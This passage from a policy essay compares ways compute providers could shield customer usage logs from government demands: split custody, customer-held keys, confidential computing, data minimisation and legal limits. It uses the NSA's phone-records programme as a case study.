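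Anthropic initially took the opposite view, requiring customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of retention and arguing that this was essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. In November 2026 it opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers hold the logs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes its aim as detecting misuse while maintaining zero retention. Both companies are now trying to detect misuse without keeping readable logs, though their systems are too new to have much of a track record.

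Lu describes options at Amazon, Microsoft and Google that already let cloud customers hold the keys to their own files. These keys don't protect usage logs, because the provider writes those itself. A provider could extend the idea by encrypting each finished usage record to the customer's public key and deleting the readable copy. It could then give an agency only encrypted data, and the agency would have to ask the customer for the private key.

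For an honest customer, this is better than split custody because the customer learns of the demand and can contest it. After a break-in, the customer can also read its own history without waiting for three custodians. A company still can't refuse a valid order on the ground that the records would incriminate it, because American law gives that right only to individuals.

The method fails when the customer is the suspect. Whoever rented chips to attack the hospital could delete the key, and a front company might disappear with it. To guard against this, a provider could encrypt each log key twice, once to the customer and once to the custodians' joint key. The customer could open its own records at any time, and investigators could go to the custodians if the customer refused or disappeared. The drawback is that an agency could choose between the customer and the custodians, depending on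 which was easier to compel.

### Confidential computing

Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing "could ensure compute providers cannot be compelled by governments to hand over sensitive data". The chip encrypts the memory a program uses. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer requests from the chip a signed hash of the program it is running. If the hash matches the version the customer expects, the customer's software sends the key to the data.

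The three largest cloud companies all sell such services. Lu explains that Amazon's staff can maintain the protected machines only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives them access to customer data. An order to Amazon for a customer's training data should therefore produce nothing readable, unless the company keeps another copy or changes the system.

Heim and colleagues' claim about compelled disclosure is reasonable for code, training data and prompts, but it does not apply to most of the records that split custody is meant to protect. The provider still writes and reads usage logs, so investigators could still obtain them, but not the content. Heim and colleagues also cite research in which classifiers identified types of computing work from power readings alone, about as accurately as in the MIT experiment.

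In 2024 Heim and colleagues cautioned that using confidential computing to prove facts about AI workloads had not been fully validated in live data centres. Apple, Meta and Google have since built the technology into AI services for the public, but to protect people's requests, not to report on workloads to a regulator. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on this technology, lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges.

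Customers would notice a program change ordered by a government only if they checked each new hash against published source code. They also have to trust the chip. In 2025 researchers broke the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacks required physical access to the machine, but they are still a serious threat here because the provider owns the building. An agency with a warrant, or a provider under orders, could get that access.

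### Legal limits and public reporting

The simplest option is to leave readable logs with the provider and make it harder for the government to demand them. Legislators could require a judge's approval for every request, narrow the types of record that officials can ask for, and make agencies and companies publish how many requests they send and receive. The provider's security team could still search all the logs at once, and investigators could still get any records they had a good reason to see.

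Lu recommends limits of this kind for compute rules, so that officials could request only objective figures on usage and transactions, and only from certain companies. She acknowledges that regulators will find the rules less useful if they receive less information.

Public reports show the scale of government requests but not whether any of them was justified. American companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad bands, such as 0–499. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's disclosure for 2022, which gave a range of 42,000 to 43,996 accounts.

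### What happened to American phone records

The United States has tested this approach on phone records. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA collect records of Americans' calls in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long. The law allowed the government to demand only records "relevant" to an investigation, but the court secretly accepted that the entire collection was relevant because the NSA might need to search it. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law had never authorised it.

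President Obama appointed five experts to review the NSA's surveillance. In December 2013 they concluded that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that the government could readily have obtained the useful ones with ordinary court orders. They recommended that the government stop storing the records, leave them with the phone companies or a private third party, and require a court order for access. A third party would have resembled a custodian, but it would have held everyone's records in readable form, so the government could still have read them with one court order.

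In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and left the records with the phone companies, without requiring them to keep records for longer than they already did. The NSA had to give the court a specific search term, usually a phone number, and show reasonable suspicion that the term was linked to international terrorism. The companies then supplied, daily for up to 180 days, the call records of that number and of every number it had been in contact with.

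This still produced a lot of data. If a suspect has 100 contacts and each of them has 100 others, one approved number leads to about 10,000 people. ODNI reported that the NSA received 151 million call records in 2016 from orders with 42 targets. In 2018, orders with 11 targets produced 434 million records, or about 39 million per target. Both years' totals count many records more than once.

In May 2018 the NSA began deleting all the call records it had received under the new law since 2015. Phone companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive, and it could not separate those from the rest. A similar problem occurred that October, and the NSA suspended the programme early the next year.

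The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in 2020 and found no deliberate abuse. But over about four years the programme had cost $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After one of those reports, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other led to a new investigation. The legal authority expired in March 2020.

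Under the new law, the NSA no longer held its own copy of everyone's records, and the published counts let outsiders see how many records a few orders could produce. But the legal limits depended first on a secret court's reading of one word, and later on phone companies sending only what an order covered. Custodians who checked every log key against an order could have caught some of the excess in stored records, but not in the new records supplied each day.

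A compute order could spread similarly, for example if it covered every account that had shared a network address with a suspect's account. Legislators who choose this option should therefore limit how many customers each order can reach, as well as how many orders officials can obtain.

### Comparing the five approaches

| Approach | Stored data | Future data | Investigation | Cost | Who must be trusted |
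|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split custody | Encrypted, unless enough custodians comply | Exposed if the provider must keep readable copies | Full records, after a delay | Several custodians, secure hardware, legal advice | Most of the custodians, and the provider to delete its copies |
| Collecting less and deleting sooner | Only what the provider has not yet deleted | Exposed if a court orders new logging or stops deletion | Little or nothing after deletion | Low, with savings on storage | The provider and firms with copies |
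| Customer-held keys | Encrypted, unless the customer complies | Exposed if the provider must keep readable copies | Full records if the customer cooperates and still has the key | Moderate, plus the risk of lost keys | The customer, and the provider to delete its copies |
| Confidential computing | Usage logs readable, code and data protected | Usage logs exposed; content exposed if someone changes the program or breaks the hardware | Usage logs only | Special hardware and some loss of speed | The chip maker and whoever checks the software |
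| Legal limits and reporting | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the law allows | Full records, immediately | Low for the provider | Legislators, courts, agencies and the provider |

A provider could match the method to the type of record. It can average or delete minute-by-minute chip readings, which few investigations need for long. Customer-held keys and confidential computing suit code, training data and prompts. Invoices and the most recent logs have to stay readable, so only the law can protect them.

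Splitting custody has a distinct advantage for older, detailed records that the provider no longer needs but an investigator might, especially if the customer is a suspect or has disappeared. The clearest examples are sign-in histories and hourly records of which machines a customer used, from when the security team can no longer read them until the provider deletes them.
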